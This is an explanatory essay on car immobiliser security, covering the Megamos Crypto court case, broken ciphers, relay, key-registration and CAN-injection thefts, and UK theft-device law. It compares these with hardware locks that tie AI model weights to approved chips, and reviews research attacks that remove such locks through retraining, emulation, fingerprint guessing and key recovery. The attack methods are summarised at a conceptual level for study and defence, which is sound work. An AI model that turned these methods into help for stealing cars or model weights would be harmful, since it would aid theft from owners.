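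The judge also rejected the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure and said that responsible academics would have agreed to a further delay. Carolina and Paterson replied that he had misunderstood the term. A fixed publication date is essential to the practice, because a manufacturer that can keep postponing publication has little reason to repair anything. They also doubted that the injunction did much for security, since the judge had acknowledged that other people could obtain the cipher by accessible means.

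The computer scientist Ed Felten argued more broadly for publication in Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*. He wrote that engineers learn from detailed studies of how products failed, and that Volkswagen seemed mainly to fear embarrassment. A reader replied by quoting the judgment, in which Birss said he would have refused an injunction sought to avoid embarrassment. Birss had also pointed out that the researchers could still say publicly that an attack existed, and that the companies now had a chance to respond.

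Volkswagen's best argument was that a carmaker cannot repair millions of cars in nine months, so a deadline that works for software may leave drivers exposed. But software containing the cipher was already on sale, and the injunction did not change that, so withholding the paper mostly kept the information from people who would not have looked for it.

The two sides were also closer than the lawsuit suggests. The same reader quoted the judge as saying that EM and Delphi had asked the researchers in June 2013 to remove one definition from the paper, and that the researchers had refused. According to Radboud University's account in Computable (2015), negotiations between lawyers then made no progress for a long time, until an informal meeting in London in autumn 2014. Volkswagen agreed to publication after a proposal to remove one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculation.

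The paper appeared in August 2015. It omits a definition with the same number as the one the judge mentioned, so the settlement apparently gave the companies what two of them had requested before the ruling. Bart Jacobs, who led the Nijmegen research group, said the omission made it harder to reconstruct the cipher for misuse but left the science intact.

The same group had won a similar case in the Netherlands in 2008. The chip maker NXP tried to block a paper on the Mifare Classic, a chip for transport cards, but a court in Arnhem allowed publication on free expression grounds (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008).

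Legal risk remains a concern for security researchers. *Above the Parapets*, a blog post from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas as the first qualitative study of how researchers experience that risk. According to the post, the study found that broad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith research. The project campaigns on this issue. The Megamos case concerned confidentiality rather than anti-hacking law.

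### The other immobiliser ciphers

Researchers broke at least four other immobiliser ciphers between 2005 and 2020:

- **DST40 (2005).** Bono and colleagues worked out this Texas Instruments cipher from the outside and showed that a cluster of programmable chips could try every 40-bit key.
- **Hitag2 (2012).** Verdult, Garcia and Balasch, in *Gone in 360 Seconds*, recovered keys in less than six minutes with ordinary hardware and started more than 20 vehicles with an emulator. At least 34 makes used the transponder.
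- **AUT64 (2018).** Hicks, Garcia and Oswald (2018), in *Dismantling the AUT64 Automotive Cipher*, broke two versions of a cipher with a 120-bit key. They also found strong signs that a large part of the key was the same in different vehicles.
- **DST80 (2020).** Texas Instruments introduced this cipher as a stronger successor to DST40. Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues (2020), in *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems*, found that Kia and Hyundai keys had only 24 unpredictable bits, and that Toyota derived its keys from three constants and information that anyone could read from the transponder.

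The table compares the length of each key with the approximate search that the published attacks required.

| Cipher | Key length | Approximate search |
|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 40 bits | 2⁴⁰ |
| Hitag2 | 48 bits | 2³⁵ |
| Megamos Crypto, through its internal state | 96 bits | 2⁵⁶ |
| AUT64, 8-round and 24-round versions | 120 bits | 2³⁷ and 2⁴⁸ |
| DST80, in Kia and Hyundai cars | 80 bits | 2²⁴ |

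The steps in these searches are not identical, so small differences in the number of steps mean little. But the weaker version of AUT64 needed less searching than DST40, even though its key is three times as long.

Several chip makers already sold immobiliser transponders that used the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public cipher that cryptographers have widely examined. Verdult and colleagues estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more, and said NXP had been urging carmakers to switch for years. AES avoids the kind of design fault that made it easy to search for Megamos Crypto and AUT64 keys, and nobody needs to hide the cipher from locksmiths, competitors or thieves.

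AES would not have corrected the carmakers' other mistakes. If Toyota had used AES but still computed its keys from readable serial numbers, anyone who learned the constants could have computed the keys too. AES also would not have prevented anyone from overwriting memory that had been left writable.

TechSpot's *Immobilizer security flaw leaves millions of Toyota, Hyundai, and Kia cars vulnerable* blamed the carmakers' use of DST80 rather than the cipher itself. That is fair for the predictable keys, but Wouters and colleagues also attacked a properly configured transponder. They measured its power use to reduce the key search from 2⁸⁰ to about 2⁴⁰. A strong cipher therefore needs a chip that does not leak the key through its power use.

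### Cars already on the road

Volkswagen acknowledged a security problem when the paper came out, according to NL Times' *Dutch researchers* (2015). Industry experts told Connett that repairing existing cars would mean re-engineering or replacing both the chips in the keys and the equipment in the cars, possibly at a cost of millions. The Next Web (2015) complained that the problem had gone unfixed.

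Locking a key's memory with a private PIN would stop the 30-minute attack. Even car owners could do this with suitable equipment, though few were likely to. Carmakers could give new cars random cryptographic keys. Verdult and Garcia understood that the industry had taken steps against both configuration faults, but correcting the cipher's small internal state required a new transponder design.

A car sold in 2012 with a Megamos Crypto key would stay on the road until about 2026 or 2027 if it lasted the 14.5 years typical of Dutch cars. Old designs can also keep appearing in new cars. Texas Instruments released DST80 in 2008 because DST40 was insecure, yet Wouters and colleagues describe later research that found DST40 in recent high-end models from Tesla and McLaren.

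Tesla responded more quickly when researchers found a weakness in the DST80 key of its 2018 Model S. It sent the cars an over-the-air update that let owners fix their own keys. This worked because the cars could receive new software and the keys could accept new settings. A fault in the cipher of an older transponder could not be fixed this way.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies supply parts of one lock. Garcia (2018) observes in *Automotive Cyber Security* that carmakers have traditionally passed responsibility to their main suppliers. In the Megamos case, Volkswagen heard about the paper six months after the researchers warned EM.

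### Credentials for machines

The immobiliser's check worked as designed and accepted a device that held a copied secret, so Verdult and colleagues did not need to alter the car's immobiliser unit, engine control unit or wiring. For a bound model, the equivalent target is the credential an approved machine uses to prove its identity, such as the key that signs a chip's attestations. An attacker who copies this credential can request the decryption key as an approved machine would.

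The decryption key can have the same weakness as Toyota's. A designer might encrypt the weights with a 256-bit AES key derived from a chip's serial number. An attacker would then only need to guess or read the serial number, and the other 200 or so bits would add no security. If the program that derives the key runs on customers' machines, the designer should assume that someone will analyse it, as the researchers did with the key-programming software.

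The flaw in Megamos Crypto affected every car that used it, but each theft still required access to a particular car and its key. A company that keeps the same weights on a thousand identical servers lacks this protection, because an attacker needs to succeed against only one server and can choose the one with the weakest configuration.

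## Thieves who go around the key check

To copy a Megamos Crypto key, a thief has to learn the secret stored in it. Other methods of theft instead exploit an assumption the car's designers may have made, such as that a key that answers must be nearby, that anyone with workshop equipment is honest, that nobody can read the car's own copy of the secret, or that messages on the car's internal wiring are genuine. If one of these assumptions is wrong, a thief can start the car even if its cipher has no known weakness.

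### Relaying the signal of a genuine key

Many newer cars let the driver keep the key in a pocket. The car sends a weak low-frequency signal, which a key can normally pick up only within a metre or two. The key responds on a stronger radio channel that carries up to 100 metres, and the car unlocks if the response is correct. A similar exchange through antennas inside the car allows the engine to start.

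The short range of the weak signal is the car's only evidence that the key is close. Thieves use a relay to pick up that signal beside the car and reproduce it beside the key, wherever the key is. Suppose again that car and key share the secret 37 and the car sends the challenge 58. The thieves pass 58 on to the key, which correctly answers 46. They never learn the secret and don't need it, so a better cipher or a longer secret would not stop them.

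Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, tested nine car models and one keyless system sold separately. They opened and started all ten with equipment that cost between $100 and $1,000. A relay over a cable worked at every distance they tried, up to 60 metres. With amplification, it could reach some keys from 8 metres away, far enough to activate a key lying indoors near a window. None of the cars stopped a running engine when the key was out of range, because cutting the engine on the road would be dangerous.

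A relay delays the signal slightly, but these cars could not detect the delay. The 30-metre wireless relay added about 0.12 microseconds, while even the most consistent key's response time varied by 11 microseconds, about 90 times as much. To avoid locking out the owner when a reply was slow, the cars also tolerated extra delays of at least 35 microseconds, long enough for radio waves to travel about 10 kilometres.

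Francillon and colleagues therefore proposed a key that uses distance bounding, a technique in which the car sends a challenge and times the reply to measure how far away the key is. Radio waves cover about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a key one metre away adds roughly 7 nanoseconds of travel there and back, and a key 50 metres away adds about 333. Thieves can delay the reply, but they cannot make it travel faster than light. The key has to answer almost instantly and always after the same delay, because the car would mistake any variation for distance. Some carmakers now sell keys with ultra-wideband radio, whose very short pulses make such timing possible.

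Owners of existing cars can keep the key in a metal case or take out its battery, but they lose the convenience they paid for. NZ Herald reports that some carmakers have added a motion sensor that deactivates the key when it lies still. This protects a key left on a table overnight but does little for a driver walking through a car park with the key in a pocket, which is one of the situations that Francillon and colleagues described.

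Ken Tindell, an automotive engineer, wrote in a 2023 blog post that metal boxes and sleeping keys had pushed thieves towards other methods (quoted in the link blog inks' *CAN Injection*, 2023). He gave no count of thefts in that passage, and relaying continues. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on keyless cars, still treats it as a problem that needs viable solutions from researchers and companies.

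### Registering a new key

A thief who uses a relay drives away without a key, so may be unable to restart the engine once it stops. The thief can get round this by making the car accept a new key. Because owners lose keys, a garage or locksmith must be able to add another, usually through the diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use to read fault codes. The port is inside the locked car, but Francillon and colleagues pointed out that a relay gives a thief easy access to it.

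If a car lets anyone who connects the right equipment register a new key, without checking that they have the owner's permission, a thief with that equipment can add a key to the car's list. The thief's key will then pass the challenge-response check every time, even though the check is working as designed.

Some of the evidence that thieves do this is anecdotal. In a forum discussion of *Can Injection*, posted by fanf2, a pseudonymous owner reported losing a Stellantis car twice to thieves who could program a new key in under a minute. The owner urged others to get the manufacturer's "key lockdown" update and complained that Stellantis had at first offered it for only two models, making the others bigger targets. One such comment is weak evidence of how common the method is, but Stellantis would have had little reason to develop the update if nobody were registering keys without permission.

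A car that refuses every new key also stops an owner who has lost the last key from replacing it. Somebody must be able to lift the block, and the car is then only as secure as that person's check on who owns it.

The owner of a bound model has the same problem with the list of approved machines. Companies replace servers all the time, so somebody must be able to add new ones to the list. An attacker who gains that ability can add their own machine and receive the decryption key without attacking a chip or a cipher.

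### Reading or replacing the car's copy of the secret

In the immobilisers described so far, the car stores the same secret as the key, so a thief who can read the car's copy can make a matching key without going near the owner's. The thief can also replace the unit that stores the secret with another whose key they already have, and that key will then pass the check.

Thieves need access to the car's electronics to read or replace these units, and the UNECE rules are meant to make replacement slow. But repairers do the same work legitimately, for instance when a unit has failed. Theft counts don't record the method, so they don't show how often thieves use either one.

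Digital signatures would solve part of this problem. The key signs the challenge with a private number, and the car stores only the public number needed to check the signature. A thief who reads the public number cannot sign anything with it, but one who can overwrite it with the public number of another key can still start the car. Attestation of AI chips relies on such signatures, so whoever checks an attestation has to prevent anyone from changing the list of trusted public numbers, even though the list need not be secret.

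### Ian Tabor's Toyota

In July 2022 thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, an automotive security researcher. *Thieves Discovered Using Hacking Tool Disguised as JBL Portable Speaker* reports that he had earlier posted pictures of damage to the front of the car. Thieves had caused the damage while trying to reach the wiring, though it looked like vandalism.

Tindell (2023), in *The CAN Injection attack*, explains that Tabor used Toyota's online service to look at the missing car's fault codes, and they pointed to trouble on the car's internal network. Tabor then found websites that sold theft devices for particular makes and models, bought one for Toyota and Lexus cars, and asked Tindell to help him analyse it.

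The network, called CAN (Controller Area Network), is shared wiring on which a car's electronic units broadcast short messages to one another. A basic CAN message has a label showing what it is about, but no proof of which unit sent it. In the RAV4, one unit carries out the cryptographic exchange with the key by radio. If the key responds correctly, that unit sends a message over the network instructing the engine control unit to allow the car to start.

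Tindell describes the radio exchange as very sophisticated, but the message to the engine control unit had no protection. The thieves' device connected to the network from outside the car and sent forged versions of the messages that normally come from the key unit. The doors and the engine responded as if the owner had arrived. The device did not need to answer a challenge because the engine control unit does not check the key's reply itself and acts on another unit's report that the reply was right.

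Tindell calls this a perimeter defence, in which designers protect the edge of a system and assume that no attacker can get inside. The vulnerability now has an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

The theft, the damage, the fault codes and the device all support this explanation, so the case is good evidence that thieves were using the method. It is less clear how many cars are vulnerable. The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* lists 14 makes for which sellers offered devices, at prices up to $5,400, but these were advertisements from people who sell to criminals, and Tabor and Tindell took apart only one device. The price would not deter a professional, since Auto Express' *Keyless car theft tech* quotes an estimate that criminals who buy such equipment might steal ten cars a week.

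### Making the engine check for itself

Some manufacturers sell hardware that detects forged messages on a CAN network and destroys them. Tindell found that the thieves' device could stop this hardware from working. He thinks this leaves two practical defences. One is a gateway that separates the parts of the network a thief might reach from the parts that control the engine. The gateway works only while nobody can physically reach the protected side.

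The other defence is to authenticate the messages. The key unit and the engine control unit share a secret, which the key unit uses to compute a code that it attaches to each message. The engine control unit ignores any message without the right code. The code must also change with each message, so that a thief can't replay a recorded one.

A classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, so there is little room for the code. An industry standard called SecOC uses four of the eight for authentication, leaving four for everything else. If the code fills all four authentication bytes, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a blind guess will almost never succeed. Tindell's company offers an alternative that spreads each protected message over two ordinary ones.

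Tindell thinks carmakers could add authentication to existing cars through a software update. But they would need a secure way to create, distribute and store secrets for the units in every car, and to give new secrets to replacement units. A garage that fits a new engine control unit must be able to give it those secrets, so the car's security again depends on the honesty of workshops.

Another pseudonymous commenter in the forum discussion wrote that nearly all European cars and very new American ones authenticate their immobiliser messages in some way. If so, the sellers, whose lists include BMW, Jaguar and Volkswagen, may mean older models, exploit other weaknesses or sell devices that don't work.

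The RAV4 shows that a key check doesn't protect a car if a thief can make the component that acts on the result respond without it. A system for releasing AI model weights could have the same fault. Suppose one server checks the attestations of machines that ask for the decryption key, and a second server stores the key. If the second server sends the key to any machine named in a message marked "approved", an intruder on the internal network can get the key by forging that message. The second server should check the chip's signed attestation itself, or at least require the first server to sign its approvals.

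A forged "approved" message doesn't help an intruder if the machine receiving it has only the encrypted weights, without the key. The owner can therefore concentrate on protecting the few places that store or release the key.

The owner can also prevent a simple relay, in which an unauthorised machine forwards the attestation request to a genuine chip elsewhere and returns that chip's response as its own. If the owner encrypts the decryption key so that only the chip that responded can read it, the unauthorised machine cannot use what it receives. A car cannot use this defence because it sends nothing back to the key after a correct response and starts for whoever is in the driver's seat.

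### How many thefts are electronic

*Motorists face five years in prison for breaking new driving laws* (Visavadia, 2026) describes a rapid rise in technology-enabled car theft across England and Wales, but a rise does not show what share of all car thefts these make up. The 2015 press figure for London, four in ten, is too old to describe recent thefts and does not distinguish between electronic methods.

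Better figures would be hard to collect, because the evidence usually disappears with the car. Francillon and colleagues noted that a relay leaves no physical trace. Any log the car keeps will show that the owner's key opened the door. Investigators may have to infer the method from the absence of broken glass or from a neighbour's camera footage. Tabor's theft is unusually well documented because he is a specialist in car security and the thieves damaged his car in earlier attempts.

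### Laws against theft devices

The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 made it an offence in Britain to use a signal jammer, but not to own one. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law at the end of April, creates offences of possessing, importing, making, adapting or supplying an electronic device where the circumstances raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it to steal a vehicle or something in it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

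The accused has a defence if they neither intended nor suspected such a use. Under section 150 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The same section adds the offences to the list of "lifestyle offences" in the law on confiscating criminal assets. This could affect organised gangs more than a teenager using a relay device. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle security organisation, attributes most vehicle thefts in the country to gangs, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research Welcomes New Offences on Car Theft Tech Devices* (2026).

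The new offences were still not in force in late July 2026, according to the official text of the Act, which leaves their starting date to the government. The law firm DWF's guide to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists them as awaiting commencement. Insurance Edge and Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* both mistakenly reported that they already applied. The offences therefore cannot have affected thefts in the first half of the year, except perhaps by discouraging some sellers in advance.

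These laws may be difficult to enforce because the same equipment can have honest uses. Locksmiths need tools that register keys, and Francillon and colleagues built a working relay for research for as little as $100. Parliament dealt with this by making the offence depend on the circumstances in which police find a device. An officer who finds someone with key-programming equipment will still have to work out whether that person is a thief or a locksmith.

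## Model locks that use a chip's own properties as the key

An immobiliser depends on a secret that the key and the car share, and attackers have found many ways to obtain it. The locks that Clifford and colleagues designed for AI models rely instead on differences between chips. A model's owner can train it to work properly only with one kind of arithmetic, or encrypt its weights with a key calculated from measurements of the approved chip.

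### Soft and hard locks defined

The definitions compare a locked model with the original. P(m, h) is the performance of a model m on hardware h, where higher values are better and 0 means random guessing. T(m, h) is the time m takes to run on h. L(m, A) is the locked version of m, where A is the set of authorised machines.

- On every authorised machine a, both kinds of lock must leave performance and speed almost unchanged: P(L(m, A), a) ≈ P(m, a) and T(L(m, A), a) ≈ T(m, a).
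- On every unauthorised machine u, a soft lock must make the model much worse or much slower: P(L(m, A), u) ≪ P(m, u) or T(L(m, A), u) ≫ T(m, u).
- On every unauthorised machine u, a hard lock must make the model no better than one that guesses at random: P(L(m, A), u) ≈ P(m_rand, u).

Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten categories with 93 per cent accuracy. If the locked copy is just as accurate on the wrong machine but takes ten times as long, it has a soft lock. A hard lock would have to reduce its accuracy there to about 10 per cent.

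Both definitions cover only a thief who runs the locked file as it is. A lock can therefore satisfy either definition and still be easy to remove by retraining the model or guessing the key.

### Training a model to fail

The soft locks build on two common ways of making a model cheaper to run. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and some chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, have circuits that save time by skipping zeros. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, in a number format that some chips support and others don't. A model can normally tolerate a moderate amount of either. Clifford and colleagues retrained models so that they no longer could. For pruning, the retraining minimised this quantity:

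L(f(x, p₁), y) + λ(ε − L(f(x, p₂), y))²

Here f(x, p₁) is the model's answer to an input x at the authorised level of pruning, p₁, and y is the correct answer. The function L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, so the first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term compares the loss at the unauthorised level, p₂, with a target, ε, which the researchers set at 5. The number λ controls how much the second term counts, and they set it at 1.

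A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.1. A loss of 5 means that the probability is less than 1 per cent.

Suppose the probability is 90 per cent in both settings before the retraining. The first term is then 0.1 and the second is (5 − 0.1)², or about 24, so the retraining mostly makes the model worse at p₂. Once the loss there reaches 5, the second term is zero and making the model worse no longer lowers the total. Without a fixed target, retraining could keep lowering the total by making the model ever more wrong at p₂, even if performance in the authorised setting suffered.

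A similar formula produced the locks on number formats. The table gives some of the results. ResNet50 is an image classifier, and BERT is an early language model, used here to judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Model | Authorised setting | Unauthorised setting | Original accuracy | Locked, authorised | Locked, unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 10 categories | Unpruned | 50% pruned | 93% | 94% | 10% |
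| ResNet50, 100 categories | Unpruned | 5% pruned | 78% | 69% | 6% |
| BERT, 2 categories | Unpruned | 25% pruned | 93% | 93% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 32-bit | 8-bit MiniFloat | 88% | 92% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | 16-bit | Int8 | 87% | 91% | 30% |
| ResNet50 | Int8 | 8-bit MiniFloat | 89% | 50% | 43% |

The pruning locks worked well by this measure. Without a lock, pruning 5 or 25 per cent of the weights lowered these models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so nearly all of the damage came from the lock. The locks on number formats were less complete. They left accuracy at 25 or 30 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that guessing among ten categories would give, although Clifford and colleagues describe the result as close to random guessing.

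The lock failed for the pair in the last row, int8 and 8-bit MiniFloat. Both formats use eight bits, and they represent the weights too similarly for the retraining to separate them. The retraining lowered the owner's accuracy by 39 points, and the thief's accuracy was only seven points lower than the owner's.

A more basic problem is that the authorised setting in the pruning tests was the ordinary, unpruned model, which doesn't need a chip that skips zeros. A thief with enough computing power can run that model and get the same accuracy as the owner. A thief can also use the 32-bit format, which nine of the ten AI chips in the researchers' comparison support. These locks stop a thief from shrinking the model to save money or fit it on a smaller device, but they don't tie it to particular hardware.

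The pruning locks also reduce accuracy sharply only at the locked level of pruning, and much less at other levels, so the owner has to know which level a thief will use. If the owner doesn't know, Clifford and colleagues suggest locking at 5 per cent, because that also reduces accuracy at the heavier levels of pruning that would save a thief time. In two of the image tests, locking at 5 per cent lowered the owner's own accuracy by 9 or 10 points.

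### Undoing a soft lock

A thief who has suitable data can try to restore a locked model's accuracy by retraining it. Clifford and colleagues tested this on image models. For models locked at 50 per cent pruning, retraining restored most of the accuracy in about five epochs, or passes through the training data, compared with the 25 needed to create the lock. Models locked at 5 or 25 per cent did not return to the accuracy of an unlocked model. In some tests, adding random noise to the weights also restored much of the accuracy, with far less computation than retraining, but in others it restored almost none.

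The cost of retraining deters a thief only if it is high compared with the value of the model. Clifford and colleagues say that removing a lock can cost about as much as originally adapting the model to its task. For a large language model, most of the expense comes earlier, in the general training that produces its basic abilities, so a thief who repeats only the adaptation still spends much less than the model cost to train. The need for data is a better obstacle if the model was trained on private data, such as medical records.

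If the authorised version depends on a special feature of a chip, a thief can emulate the feature in software, which leaves the accuracy intact but slows the model down. In tests on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, processed 3,505 tokens (pieces of words) a second using the card's own support for 8-bit arithmetic and 1,865 using emulation. For a very heavily pruned version, the figures were 4,692 and 2,468.

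Emulation therefore made the whole model run at a little over half speed, although individual multiplications of large matrices took 2.7 to 3.5 times as long. A thief could compensate by using twice as many chips. Needing the extra chips might deter a small business that wants to avoid a licence fee, but hardly anyone willing to go to the trouble of stealing a leading model.

### Measuring the chip to make a key

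A hard lock has two parts, a fingerprint and a way of using it to scramble the weights. The owner distributes only the scrambled weights. When an authorised machine loads the model, its software measures the fingerprint again and uses it to restore the weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues propose three fingerprints.

The first is a clock count. A program makes the graphics card add numbers repeatedly and counts how many ticks of the card's clock this takes. The result has five hexadecimal digits, so it holds at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values.

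The second comes from rounding errors. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Real chips and their software differ in such choices. A long calculation accumulates many small errors, and the standard function SHA-256 turns them into a 256-bit number.

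Neither fingerprint is really secret, because cards of the same model share them. Anyone who can buy or rent one of those cards can measure it and then restore the weights on any machine. The published clock counts for nearly 40 combinations of card and software include only ten different values. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, gave the same count as the professional A6000. Rounding errors distinguished the combinations better, with 27 values, but a thief can easily try 27 keys. Each result is 256 bits long, but like Toyota's immobiliser keys, it depends on information that outsiders can discover.

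Rounding errors also change with the software. The A6000 produced three different fingerprints under seven combinations of software versions. An owner who installs an update may therefore lose access to the model until someone locks it again for the new version. Clifford and colleagues suggest that locks could tolerate small differences, but a lock that accepts more machines also gives a thief more chances to find one that works.

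The third fingerprint can identify an individual chip. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a property that arises from tiny manufacturing variations and that nobody can deliberately reproduce. When a certain kind of memory powers on, each of its cells settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip and can supply more than 256 bits. A few cells change between readings, so the design needs error correction to produce the same key every time. This is by far the strongest of the three fingerprints, but Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that it requires firmware support that is currently missing.

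*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that would use the same array of memory cells to produce a PUF key and to run the model. The owner sends a challenge along with the encrypted weights, and the chip's response to it is the decryption key. A car sends its key a new challenge at every start, but here the challenge has to stay the same because the encrypted file does. Anyone who records the response once can therefore decrypt that file on any machine, a weakness shared with early fixed-code immobilisers. The demonstration tested the model's arithmetic on an array of only 16 by 16 cells.

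### Why wrong guesses should look plausible

The obvious way to scramble the weights using a chip's fingerprint is to encrypt them with AES, the public cipher that some newer car keys use. Clifford and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier. Its accuracy was 95.4 per cent with the correct fingerprint, the same as before encryption, and 10 per cent with any other, equal to random guessing.

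However, plain AES makes wrong guesses easy to recognise. Most weights in a trained model are close to zero, whereas decryption with the wrong key produces random bytes, many of which decode to extremely large or small numbers. A thief can reject a wrong key after looking at a few of these numbers, without running the model. If wrong keys produced numbers that looked like real weights, the thief would have to test the model on examples after every guess.

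One way to lock a model to a chip is to shuffle its weights in an order set by the chip's fingerprint. If the weights are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.05, a wrong guess at the fingerprint gives the same three numbers in a different order, so an attacker can't tell from their distribution whether the guess was right. Shuffling isn't full encryption, because it exposes the weights' values, but guessing the fingerprint is still much easier than working out the order of ten million weights directly.

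The other way is to disguise the weights before encrypting them with AES. The owner replaces each weight with roughly its percentile among all the weights, which spreads the values evenly from 0 to 1. A table stored with the model converts percentiles back into weights. After decryption with a wrong key, the table turns random percentiles into numbers mostly close to zero, like real weights. The researchers first tried a standard bell curve instead of the table, but it turned the most extreme weights into infinities and ruined the model.

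### How long guessing takes

The published figure for the processor time needed to try every fingerprint is a number of seconds multiplied by 2ᵇ, where b is the number of unpredictable bits. A 20-bit fingerprint has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible values.

| Method | Seconds per guess | Time for all 20-bit fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AES | 0.3 | 3.6 days |
| Disguised weights, then AES | 1.3 | 15.8 days |
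| Shuffling | 2.7 | 32.8 days |

These times are for a single processor, and on average a thief would find the right value in half the time. With 100 processors, a thief could try every value in less than an hour for plain AES and in about eight hours for shuffling. The clock count gives even less protection than this, because a thief could try the ten published values in 27 seconds, at 2.7 seconds each.

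Trying every value of 256 unpredictable bits would take about 10⁶⁹ years at 0.3 seconds a guess, and no realistic number of processors would make the search practical.

Disguising the weights helps much less than lengthening the key. Shuffling makes each guess take nine times as long as with plain AES, which is about the same gain as adding three bits to the key. Clifford and colleagues expect a greater benefit for larger models, which take longer to test. Even if each guess took a minute, though, a 20-bit search would take two years on one processor but less than a day on 1,000. The disguise is therefore useful mainly when the key is too short, and an owner with a good 256-bit key hardly needs it.

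All the hard-lock tests used ResNet18, which has roughly ten million weights. Unscrambling it took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds. The researchers expect this time to grow in proportion to the number of weights, which would mean at least eight hours of processor time for a model with a trillion weights, using the same unoptimised code. However, an owner could split the work among many processors and would need to do it only when loading the model. Scale is probably not a serious obstacle to encryption, but the soft-lock results may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

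A long key also protects only against people who cannot measure the chip. Someone who controls an authorised machine could repeat the measurement or copy the restored weights from memory. The researchers leave this attacker out of their threat model.

### Secrets trained into the model

Other researchers have tried to keep usable weights out of memory entirely. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes a lock called HPNN. The owner trains the model with a secret key and then publishes the weights, which only a chip containing the key can use properly.

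Each neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and, in a common design, passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. In HPNN, some neurons have a key bit. If the bit is 0, a neuron with a total of 1.3 passes on 1.3 as usual. If the bit is 1, the chip changes the total to −1.3 and the neuron passes on zero. The model learns with these sign changes in place, so its weights are wrong for a chip that doesn't make them. Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy without the key fell by 73 to 80 percentage points.

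Attackers can recover HPNN's key, although Clifford and colleagues call HPNN a strong form of protection. In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered every bit of the key in all 12 of the tests they report in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. They needed the published weights and a working licensed chip. They sent inputs to the chip and observed its outputs, without having to open it or read its memory. The table gives the results for the longest key they tried on each network.

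| Network | Key length | Accuracy with the right key | Average accuracy with random wrong keys | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer network | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 seconds |
| ResNet | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The attack succeeds because each key bit affects one neuron, so the attacker can work out the bits in small groups, one layer at a time, instead of trying all 2¹⁹⁶ possible keys, which would be infeasible. The writable memory in Megamos Crypto had the same kind of weakness, letting an attacker find the car key's secret in parts.

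The two larger networks worked almost as well with a random wrong key as with the correct one, so the attack was hardly necessary for them. Li and colleagues had attached key bits to fewer than 200 neurons, too few for a wrong key to do much damage in a large network. In Chakraborty and colleagues' chip design, each key bit controls many neurons, which probably explains why accuracy fell so much further with that design. Li and colleagues think that building the bits into a chip's arithmetic units would make the key harder to separate into parts, but they left that for future research. Their result is strong evidence against the version they attacked, with one bit per neuron, and weaker evidence against a design in which neurons share bits.

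Retraining works against HPNN too. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) cites HPNN's own results, in which a thief with 10 per cent of the training data could bring accuracy back to 82 per cent on pictures of clothing and 79 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After training, Deep-Lock instead encrypts each weight with its own key, derived from a master key that a security chip in the device can hold. In the same retraining test, models locked this way did no better than random guessing.

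Encrypting all the weights leaves a thief nothing useful to build on. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre, chose to encrypt only the most valuable parts of a model to save time, which leaves a thief with more to start from. Deep-Lock has a different weakness. It uses two components of AES but not the complete cipher, so the long public examination of AES provides little evidence that Deep-Lock is secure. The largest model tested had 1.25 million weights, and the paper reports no attempt to break the encryption itself.

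Alam and Mukhopadhyay also point out that a Deep-Lock model needs the key for every query, so removing a check at the start does not unlock it. They say the unlocked model is therefore never left in memory. The device must still decrypt each weight to use it, so the method reduces how long the weights are exposed but cannot eliminate the exposure.

In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an image classifier to work only if a picture contains a small pattern. During training, they deliberately mislabel pictures without the pattern. The authorised machine derives the pattern from its hardware fingerprint and adds it to every picture. A ResNet18 trained this way classified 94.13 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with the pattern and 6.02 per cent without it. The second figure is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing because the model has learned to give wrong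 answers when the pattern is missing.

Yang and colleagues then attacked their own lock. An attacker who had the model file and some correctly labelled pictures, but no authorised hardware, could calculate a substitute pattern that restored accuracy to 94.26 per cent, slightly above the owner's. (Elsewhere they give 91.84 per cent.) The attack did nearly as well on most of the other models and picture sets, but much worse on the hardest set, Tiny ImageNet, where it recovered between 9 and 48 per cent.

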